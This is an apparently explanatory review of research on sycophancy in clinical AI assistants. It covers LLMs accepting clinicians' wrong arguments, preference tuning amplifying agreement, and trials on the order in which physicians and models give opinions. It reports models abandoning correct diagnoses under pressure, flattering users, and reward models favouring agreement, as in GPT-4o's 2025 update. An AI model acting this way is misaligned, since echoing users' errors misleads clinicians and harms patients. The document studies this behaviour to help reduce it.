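GPT-4o accepted every correct argument but also accepted 97% of the wrong ones. The GPT-5 reasoning settings accepted only about 27% of correct arguments and about 6% of wrong ones. Most models that were easier to correct were also easier to mislead, so a developer who makes a model more resistant to wrong arguments may also make it reject more correct ones.

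A clinician can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a model's agreement after an argument should change her confidence. GPT-4o came to agree with the clinician in 100% of runs when she was right and 97% when she was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.03, so its agreement is almost no evidence that she is right. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting came to agree in 26.3% of runs when she was right and 6.2% when she was wrong, a ratio of about 4.2. If she had thought she was as likely to be right as wrong, GPT-5's agreement should raise her confidence to about 81%. If it still disagrees, her confidence should fall only to about 44%, because GPT-5 usually keeps disagreeing whether she is right or wrong.

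In 20 of the 21 configurations, models were also less likely to accept an implausible diagnosis than a plausible one. GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of diagnoses that an experienced clinician would not have considered. Wrong arguments were usually more effective when the clinician gave reasons. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct answer in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when she only stated her view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct answer less often with reasons (42.9% of runs) than without them (73.9%). The researchers suggest that it may examine explicit reasons critically and treat a bare statement as an expert's verdict, but they did not test this explanation.

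A medical student prepared the supporting reasons and a clinician reviewed them, so even the wrong arguments were well organised and consistent with the case. Real clinicians' arguments are messier, and an assistant may respond differently to a hurried physician who types "surely it's his heart?"

### Does it matter who is asking?

The arguments about the journal cases came from someone presented as a clinician. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's stated role. It tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 500 consumer-health questions with verified answers. For each question, the user made a false claim, either as part of the first question or to challenge a correct answer.

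The table shows how often the models adopted the false claim:

| User presented as | Claim in the first question | Claim as a later challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| Nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| Medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| Physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |
| All users | 2.53% | 6.99% |

Models gave in nearly three times as often in the multi-turn conversations, but the two rates measure different things. The multi-turn rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandoned, while the single-turn rate is the share of all replies that endorsed a claim before the model had taken any position. The single-turn user also asked whether the claim was correct, whereas the multi-turn user told the model it was wrong. Ping and colleagues note that an earlier test with the same collection of questions and three proprietary models found more sycophancy in single-turn exchanges,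 so which format produces more sycophancy may depend on the models and the wording.

The odds that a challenge succeeded were 2.62 times as high when it came from a physician as when it came from a layperson, after adjusting for differences between questions and between models. Some extra deference to physicians is reasonable, because they are more likely to be right about medicine. But the physician's challenge began "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that", while the layperson's began "I read online that". These openings also differ in confidence and in the source of the claim, so we can't attribute the whole difference in odds to the speaker's profession.

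With the verified answer in their instructions, the models still abandoned 6.30% of their correct answers when challenged, compared with 7.80% without it. Medical search tools try to provide similar help by retrieving good sources. Fake sources made a false claim more persuasive in the first question but, on average, less persuasive as a later challenge, perhaps because the models then examined the source more closely.

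All these rates are far below GPT-4o's 97%, and the difference in models explains only part of the gap. A question about how many people have a disease has a settled answer, whereas the journal cases were hard enough that several diagnoses were plausible, and each wrong argument came with five reasons. Clinicians tend to consult an assistant about uncertain problems like the journal cases.

### Suggesting one diagnosis after another

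Clinicians also raise possibilities without insisting on them. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such suggestions by turning multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. A model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer. The user then suggested the other wrong answers one at a time, and the model could keep its choice or switch.

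Most of the 17 models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together. On case challenges from *JAMA* journals, GPT-4o lost 16.8 points and GPT-5.2 only 2.3. Each suggestion gives the model another chance to go wrong, so a model that resists 90% of wrong suggestions would keep its correct answer through three of them only 73% of the time, if its responses were independent. The scoring was strict, however, because it treated the first wrong switch as final.

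The models were much worse at sticking with "none of the above". When the researchers removed the correct answer, which made that the right choice, GPT-4o lost 50 points and GPT-5.2 lost 29.5. In a further test, the user suggested either a correct or an incorrect diagnosis after the model had rejected the first option. Many models that switched did so at nearly the same rate whether the suggestion was correct or incorrect, in some cases about half the time. A physician who keeps asking "could it be this?" may therefore eventually get a yes that is only weak evidence for the diagnosis.

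Newer models still have this weakness. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models in the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT at the time. When a simulated patient insisted for three turns on a wrong but plausible diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, often to a third diagnosis rather than the patient's. The patient supplied no new findings, so nothing justified a change. Manoranjan and colleagues didn't test the same claims from a clinician.

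### Expressing doubt, and asking more than once

The researchers who used the journal cases attribute part of the problem to training for consumer use, and they tested two remedies that need no retraining. One was to add to the clinician's notes that she wasn't confident and wanted an unbiased analysis. The other was to tell the model, in its standing instructions, that the clinician was inexperienced and prone to mistakes. They tried each remedy alone and both together on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

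Flawed notes had made the models list the correct diagnosis less often. All three approaches reversed most or all of that drop, and the models still benefited from expert notes. With the statement of uncertainty, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs after flawed notes, compared with 67.3% without the statement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly improved on this measure.

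The share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in more than half of runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share of potentially fatal steps that appeared in at least one run fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%, and for GPT-5 one of the approaches raised it from 40.7% to 51.9%. The percentages imply only 27 such steps, so this increase amounts to three steps and could be due to chance. Even so, a cautious prompt is not a reliable way to block the worst advice.

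In the published prompts, the sample of flawed notes with the statement of uncertainty contains the correct diagnosis and the expert's tests, which would make the remedy look effective even if the statement had no effect. This is probably a mistake in the table, because models that had received those notes should have scored close to their results with expert notes (about 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). The table needs correcting before anyone copies the method.

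A clinician who is confidently wrong is also unlikely to volunteer that she is unsure. A hospital could add a statement of uncertainty automatically, but it would then no longer indicate how sure she is.

The other remedy was to ask the same question 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Averaged over all 21 configurations, this filter cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. It works when a model repeats a bad step only occasionally. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 repeated many of the potentially fatal steps consistently, so 29.6% of these steps passed the filter for GPT-4o and 33.3% for Llama 3.3.

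The filter also removed good advice. It discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps in the expert notes, and another 6.4% never appeared in the models' answers. The Gemini models, which were best at avoiding harmful steps, kept only a little over half of the helpful ones. Generating twenty answers also takes about 20 times as much computing as generating one, and the filter needs software that can match steps that are worded differently but mean the same thing.

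### What is agreement worth?

Clinicians often ask an assistant to confirm a diagnosis they already suspect. Its agreement is useful only to the extent that it could have disagreed. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases. The physician is right 70% of the time and the assistant 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 56 (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 6 (0.3 × 0.2). They agree in 62 cases and are right in 56 of those, so agreement should make the physician about 90% confident.

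Now suppose that in half of all cases, chosen at random, the assistant repeats her diagnosis and otherwise judges independently. When she is right, it agrees with her 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). When she is wrong, it agrees 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The results are:

| In 100 cases | Independent assistant | Assistant that echoes her half the time |
|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 56 | 63 |
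| They agree and are wrong | 6 | 18 |
| Chance that an agreed diagnosis is right | 90% | 78% |
| Her mistakes that the assistant contradicts | 24 | 12 |
| Assistant's own accuracy | 80% | 75% |

The clinician and the assistant now agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that she is right. If she doesn't know about the echoing, she will be 90% confident when they agree, but she should be only 78% confident. The assistant also contradicts only 12 of her 30 mistakes, compared with 24 for an independent assistant. Its accuracy falls by only 5 points, so a hospital that checked only accuracy could easily miss that it had lost half its value as a safeguard. If the assistant echoed her every time, its agreement should leave her confidence at 70%, where it started.

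Hard cases can mislead both the clinician and the assistant, so the true figure would usually be below 90% even without echoing. But with more than two possible diagnoses, two independent judges would agree on a wrong one by chance less often.

The experiment with the journal cases did not measure how the models' answers affected clinicians, so it can't show that a physician becomes more confident when the assistant repeats her own diagnosis. The results of Kourtidis and colleagues make this plausible, because physicians in their experiments seemed less willing to reconsider when they saw their first guess on a list of suggestions. To test this directly, researchers would have to let physicians share a wrong diagnosis with the assistant in some cases and withhold it in others, and record their confidence before and after the reply.

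A clinician who wants a second opinion can give the assistant the findings and leave out her suspicions. The researchers recommend getting the model's differential before sharing one's own, particularly with models that defer easily. This limits her influence on the model, but the model's differential may influence her if she hasn't already written down her own. She also still influences the model by choosing which findings to include.

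## What does preference tuning contribute?

The researchers who tested models on journal cases blamed the models' deference partly on training for consumer use. Preference tuning is the most likely cause within that training, because people may prefer answers that agree with them. Its effect on medical advice depends on how strongly raters favour agreement and how much the tuning amplifies that preference.

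### How the training works

Preference tuning comes late in a model's development. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to imitate a broad set of ideal answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

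In the textbook version of this last stage, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score, called its reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If 62 of 100 raters choose A, its reward must be about 0.5 higher than B's. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. The model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

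Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × drift

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures drift, or how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Without this penalty, the model would learn to give only the highest-scoring answer to each question, even where the reward model had scored it too highly.

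The problem has an exact solution. The best new model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the sum of these products over all possible answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this solution in detail but define β the other way round, so a larger value means stronger optimisation. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Real training only approximates the solution, because raters supply a limited number of comparisons and no model can match every set of probabilities.

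### From a mild preference to frequent agreement

Suppose the breathless man's physician mistakenly suspects heart failure and tells an assistant so. Before preference tuning, the model would agree with her 20% of the time and correct her 80%. Raters slightly prefer the agreeing answer, so its reward is 0.5 higher. If β is 0.25, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the tuned model would agree with her about 65% of the time.

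A reward difference of 0.5 means that only 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, yet out of 100 such mistakes by the physician, the model would contradict about 35 after tuning, down from 80 before. The result depends heavily on β, since the agreeing answer's share would rise to only 29% with a β of 1 but to 97% with a β of 0.1. The same procedure can also make a model less sycophantic. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, tuning with a β of 0.25 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

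The effect of tuning also depends on the starting probability. In this example, an agreeing answer that starts at 1% rises to only 7%. Shapira and colleagues show that tuning changes little when one answer already has nearly all the probability. Clinicians often ask about cases where the answer is uncertain, and in those cases a biased reward can shift the model's answers more.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

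In the classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic. They then looked for features that predicted which answer raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

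Sharma and colleagues also compared replies to 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic replies would presumably have beaten corrections less often. This is still worrying for medicine because a rater without medical training may be unable to tell a sound correction from a fluent defence of the wrong diagnosis.

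Agreeing with the user is sometimes right, but older work often didn't separate agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated the two in three collections of ratings, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user.

| Collection of ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | More minus less |
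|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it is appropriate. When users made a valid factual claim, the preference for the more agreeable answer exceeded 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For false claims, the results varied between collections. When the false claim was moral or interpersonal, Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly towards correction. Higher stakes strengthened the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena and weakened it in HH-RLHF. Who rates the answers, and under what instructions, therefore seems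 to matter a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on good ratings could still come to associate agreement itself with reward if many users in its training data are right.

These margins show how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, but the direction in which tuning pushes a model also depends on how strong those preferences were. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an overwhelming preference affects the rewards far more than a slight one. Suppose that for nine corrections in ten, 55% of raters prefer agreement, but the tenth explains the mistake so well that 99% prefer the correction. Raters then favour agreement in most comparisons, but corrections receive a reward about 0.3 higher on average. The proof by Shapira and colleagues uses this average, so a few strongly preferred corrections can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

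Shapira and colleagues also measured rewards directly. They took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Tuning on such rewards would make a model more sycophantic on those questions, though more truthful on the rest.

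They suspect that the problem is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. If they are right, the same would apply to a medical product trained on physicians' ratings of the replies they received. A physician who wrongly suspected heart failure might rate a reply highly because it agreed.

### What happens when developers optimise for the reward

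A simple stand-in for preference tuning is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. As Shapira and colleagues generated more answers per question, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. They also compared a model that had only supervised fine-tuning with a version that had reinforcement learning as well. The second was more sycophantic, as the theory predicts.

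The results for Claude 2 were less consistent, with some kinds of sycophancy increasing during reinforcement learning and others not. Using Claude 2's reward model to select among an earlier Claude model's answers made the selected answers less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, though a reward model prompted to favour truthful answers worked better. Sharma and colleagues suggest that agreement was only one of several things the reward model favoured.

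Developers can also replace human ratings with a language model that judges answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 qualities chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. For each quality, they trained one copy to show it and another to show its opposite.

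After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained for these qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, and those trained for the opposite did so in 36.9%. The gap had grown throughout training. A copy trained with neutral criteria agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of replies, so most of the inappropriate agreement occurred regardless of what the criteria rewarded. Twenty randomly chosen qualities produced gaps in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that such criteria can cause sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

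The best-known failure was in a commercial product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial had liked the update, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. This account supports the idea that users' approval can reward sycophancy, but it also credits the main reward signal with restraining it. However, it is the company's explanation of its own mistake, and is not based on an experiment that isolated each change.

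### Training a model to be warm

A friendly manner can reduce accuracy even if training doesn't reward agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote AI assistants' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 70B, on these replies.

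The warm models made 8.6 percentage points more errors than the originals on a set of medical questions. Averaged over four sets of questions, the difference was 7.4 points, and it rose to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The difference was about 7 points even when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points seem to come from extra agreement with the user. The rest is a general loss of accuracy, which could mislead even a physician who hadn't told the model what she suspected.

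Expressions of sadness widened the gap to 11.9 points, while admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2. Clinicians describing a patient are less likely to mention their own sadness, so the result for plain medical questions probably applies better to them. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so these tests would not reveal the problem.

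Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. The extra training alone therefore can't explain the warm models' errors, although warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with no raters or reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about preference tuning. If raters reward warmth, which the experiment didn't test, preference tuning could have the same drawback.

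### Agreement, confident wording and a single answer

Preference tuning could affect clinicians by making an assistant agree with their errors, by making its answers sound more convincing, or by making it give one neat answer instead of several possibilities. The evidence is best for agreement. Reward models favour agreement on many questions where the user is wrong, and optimising for those rewards makes models agree with such errors more often. But these results come mostly from non-medical questions, and they don't show how much more often a clinician keeps a wrong diagnosis because preference tuning made an assistant agree with it.

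Preference tuning could produce confident wording because raters who can't check an answer may judge it by how convincing it sounds. The human raters' trouble with hard misconceptions fits this idea, but Sharma and colleagues compared endorsements with corrections and didn't vary confidence separately. A model also learns fluent prose from its original training text and the ideal answers it later imitates. The experiments on rewards and warmth described above therefore can't show that preference tuning makes a model sound surer than it should.

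A preference for single answers is plausible for a similar reason. Clinicians who dislike ranked lists, like some in the study by Rahdari and colleagues, might well rate a single recommendation higher. In an invented example, a model replies "heart failure" 60% of the time and "heart failure or a clot" 40% of the time, and raters prefer the shorter reply by 62% to 38%. With a β of 0.25, tuning would raise the shorter reply's share to over 90%, so a physician who asked twice would usually get the same single diagnosis both times. The format also depends on the instructions, since tuned models can still write lists when asked, as GPT-4 did in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

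### Copying, instructions and limited reasoning

A model could echo a clinician without any preference tuning. In medical records, the final diagnosis probably often matches the doctor's initial suspicion, so a model trained to predict such text would tend to favor that suspicion. This could explain much of the content steering in the journal cases, including the missed diagnoses after flawed notes. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training contributed.

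The effect of warmth may also come from the original training text. People often avoid contradicting each other when they want to be kind, and Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesised that a model trained to write warmly would do the same.

Copying poorly explains why models abandon a diagnosis when the patient hasn't suggested another. Manoranjan and colleagues included simulated patients who expressed mild doubt but named no diagnosis. Models changed their leading diagnosis more often for these patients than for most of the patients who insisted on a particular disease. Preference tuning might teach a model to back down in this way, but so might imitating conversations in which people back down when challenged.

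Instructions and other text in the prompt can produce similar behaviour without further training. An earlier version of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that telling two models to be warm also raised their error rates, by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief. The effect was generally weaker and less consistent than that of warmth training.

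Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how information about the user affects 14 models. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average. A different person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Preference tuning may be one reason for this range, but the models also differ in size, original training and other ways. An assistant that remembers a physician's specialty and past opinions gives its model similar information, though the experiment included no real users.

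Limited reasoning is the remaining alternative to preference tuning as an explanation. In the journal-case experiment, flawed notes hurt GPT-5's performance less the more it reasoned, which a difference in preference tuning is unlikely to explain. But reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will resist errors. In tests by Ping and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B abandoned correct answers 14.1% of the time when challenged, the highest rate of any model tested. Another reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did so only 2.7% of the time.

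Ping and colleagues also found that the question affected sycophancy more than the model did. In conversations with a later challenge, a question unusually prone to sycophancy had about 16 times the odds of a sycophantic answer that an average question had, compared with 5.6 times for an unusually sycophantic model relative to an average one. Models may give in mostly where their knowledge is weak. If so, limited knowledge and preference tuning could together produce sycophancy, because a biased reward has the largest effect on answers the model was already unsure about.

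The evidence supports the claim that preference tuning sometimes increases a model's agreement with false beliefs, but not that tuning is the cause whenever a model repeats a clinician's opinion. When the clinician only left a diagnosis out of her notes, simple copying seems at least as likely an explanation.

### What would a clean test need?

For a clean test, researchers would first use supervised fine-tuning to teach a base model to follow instructions, since clinicians could hardly use it otherwise. They would then apply preference tuning to one copy of the model and leave another as it was. They would randomly assign clinicians to one of the two copies and have them share their suspicions in some cases but not in others. Another group would work with the advice hidden, so the researchers could measure excess agreement for each copy.

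The two copies would probably differ in accuracy as well as deference. To help separate the effects of these differences, the researchers could compare clinicians' decisions in cases where both copies gave the same wrong diagnosis. They could also isolate the effect of wording by rewriting one copy's replies in the other's style without changing the diagnoses.

None of the experiments described so far meets these conditions. Shapira and colleagues compared versions of a model with and without reinforcement learning, but no clinicians used them. The trials with physicians tested only finished models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Manoranjan and colleagues tested two models built from the same base, but the models differed in medical training, not in preference tuning.

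The test would also have to be large. Detecting a 5-point difference between the copies would take about 1,500 consultations with wrong advice in each group, by the same calculation that gave 130 for a 17-point difference. Researchers could first run both copies on the journal cases, with and without a clinician's notes, and recruit clinicians only if the copies responded differently.

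## Can workflow and warnings reduce anchoring?

Hospitals can't retrain the models they buy, but they can decide when clinicians see an assistant's answer, how much of their thinking it receives, and what warnings appear beside its advice. Having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they read the reply seems the obvious remedy for anchoring, but a clinician who then shares her diagnosis with the model may steer the model instead.

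### Which opinion should come first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians. Nearly all worked in internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers customised the model only by giving it a long set of standing instructions. They used the same vignettes and scoring as the US diagnosis trial in which ordinary GPT-4 had hardly helped physicians, and again allowed an hour for up to six cases.

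The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted a vignette into the assistant, read its five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, and then wrote their own answers. The 43 in the clinician-first group wrote their answers first, using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted their answers and the vignette into the assistant, read its reply, and revised or kept their answers. Physicians in both groups could also see a table comparing their opinion with the assistant's and question the assistant about it.

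Average scores were 85% for AI-first, 82% for clinician-first and 75% with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 87%. The adjusted differences were:

| Comparison | Whole score (95% confidence interval) | Final diagnosis and next steps only |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first over conventional resources | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15.0) | |
| Clinician-first over conventional resources | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | 14.9 points (6.0 to 23) |
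| AI-first over clinician-first | 3.0 points (−1.7 to 7.6) | 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) |

The total scores don't show which order was better, because the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Physicians did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which determine what happens to a patient, when the assistant went first. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and its design makes that result hard to interpret.

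No separate group worked without AI, so the 75% comes from the clinician-first group's answers before they consulted the assistant. The AI-first group's 9.9 points are therefore a comparison with different physicians, while the clinician-first group's 6.8 points are a change in the same physicians' results after they consulted the assistant. Some of that change may come from a second look at the case, since no comparison group reconsidered without advice. The researchers also assigned whole online sessions of up to five physicians to one order or the other, so a few unusual sessions could have affected the comparison.

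The researchers planted no errors in the advice either. GPT-4 outscored the unaided physicians by about 12 points, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The AI-first group's better decisions could even result from anchoring on good advice. Everett and colleagues suspect that an AI's opinion is more persuasive when it comes first, but they didn't measure how far physicians moved towards it. The trial can't show which order does less damage when the assistant is wrong.

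In the clinician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (8%) after physicians consulted the assistant and rose in 52. On the four-point scale for these decisions, the gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13. It is unclear how many of the 12 losses came from wrong advice, because people sometimes abandon a right answer on their own.

### Order effects in X-ray reading

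An earlier study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), compared the two orders when the AI was wrong. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An image-recognition system, not a language model, gave each finding a confidence score and flagged it if the score reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags along with the image, while the other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing them.

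Comparing findings just above and just below the cutoff shows the flag's influence, because a finding that scores 61% is barely more likely to be real than one that scores 59%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the cutoff and 20% of those just below it. Those who answered first reported 40% and 25%. The flag seems to have influenced the AI-first group much more. The smaller gap in the other group probably reflects the X-rays more than the flags, since these radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI.

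Whether following the flags helped depended on whether they were right. For findings on which radiologists usually agree, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw the AI's output first | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist answered first | 94% | 66% |

By these rounded figures, AI-first would be the more accurate order if the AI erred in fewer than about one in three cases. The study was far too small to establish that threshold, but it shows why a trial with a mostly accurate assistant would tend to favour AI-first.

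Order hardly mattered for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one, 67% of AI-first answers and 65% of the others reported it. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

A study of hormone disorders found the opposite effect of order on agreement. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a medically tuned language model that searches the research literature, on 82 difficult cases. Five junior specialists made their own diagnoses before reviewing PULSE's suggestions, while three other junior specialists and three trainees had the suggestions from the start. Accuracy was similar, but the physicians who answered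 first gave final diagnoses closer to PULSE's, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other group.

These groups were tiny, and only one of them included trainees, so order may not explain the difference. The two studies are also compatible. The radiologists were reading a familiar kind of image and trusted their first answers. The junior specialists had good reason to defer to PULSE, because they faced rare diseases that it diagnosed correctly 57% of the time, while their peers working unaided were right only about a third of the time. Writing down a diagnosis first may protect clinicians only if they have some confidence in it.

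### When the model reads the clinician's answer

In the clinician-first group of the physician trial, the assistant also received the physician's opinion before giving its own. The standing prompt required the model to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but the researchers noticed signs of those answers in the lists it was supposed to produce independently.

Everett and colleagues then took 29 consultations from each group, on the same two vignettes, and compared the model's lists with the clinician-first physicians' initial answers. The model's list included all three of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the clinician-first consultations and in 3% of the AI-first consultations, where the model hadn't been given those diagnoses. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% of the clinician-first consultations and 24% of the AI-first ones.

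The 45-point difference for diagnoses is evidence of content steering. The model's list had five places, so if three went to the clinician's own diagnoses, only two remained for anything she hadn't thought of. But the sample is small, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the transcripts. They also didn't score whether the shared diagnoses were correct.

Content steering might explain part of the AI-first group's advantage, since that group received an opinion from a model that hadn't been given theirs. In the survey, 97% of physicians in the clinician-first group agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential. In the AI-first group, 96% agreed, so the survey doesn't show that echoing raised anyone's confidence. But the clinician-first group had less reason for added confidence, because the AI's recommendations were often partly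 their own.

A clinician who writes down her diagnosis before seeing the model's answer keeps her judgement independent of it. But if she then shows her diagnosis to the model, its answer is no longer independent of hers. If she sees the model's answer first, she loses her own independence.

### Keeping the opinions apart

The physician's and the model's opinions can stay independent if software stores both before revealing either. In the breathlessness case, the physician would enter the man's symptoms, history and test results, then write her differential in a separate box that the model can't access. Meanwhile, the model would generate its own differential from the findings alone. The software would then lock both lists and show them side by side. "Heart failure" would appear in both lists and "pulmonary embolism" only in hers, so she could easily see the model's omission, which she overlooked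 in the original case.

The standing prompt's failure suggests that telling the model to ignore the clinician's opinion is a poor substitute for withholding it. Telling the model that she is unsure of her diagnosis reduced steering in the journal cases, but it is also only a partial substitute. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), the study that used those cases, includes a prompt that comes closer to withholding her opinion. The assistant pauses after receiving the case and asks whether the clinician wants to share her assessment. If she declines, it analyses the case alone, presents its findings and only then invites her assessment. The two opinions are then independent, provided that she wrote hers down before reading the reply.

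In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians did this by accident when they wrote their answers but pasted in only the vignette. There were too few of them to show whether it helped, so the full arrangement still needs a trial. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, which tested six models in simulated consultations with biased patients, indirectly supports changing a system's structure. Prompting offered limited protection, while pairing a conversational model with a reasoning model restored most of the lost accuracy.

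Separation doesn't stop the clinician from influencing the model through the findings she enters. The software could take the findings directly from the medical record, but it would have to remove labels such as a triage nurse's "CHF" to avoid passing on someone else's anchor.

Once both lists are on the screen, the physician has to settle any disagreements. In the earlier example with two possible diseases, she was right 70% of the time and an independent assistant 80%. They disagreed in 38 of 100 cases, and the assistant was right in 24 of those and the physician in 14. Her accuracy would rise to 80% if she always deferred, no better than the assistant alone, and stay at 70% if she never did, as the veterinary radiologists almost never did. To do better than the assistant alone, she has to pick the right answer in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%).

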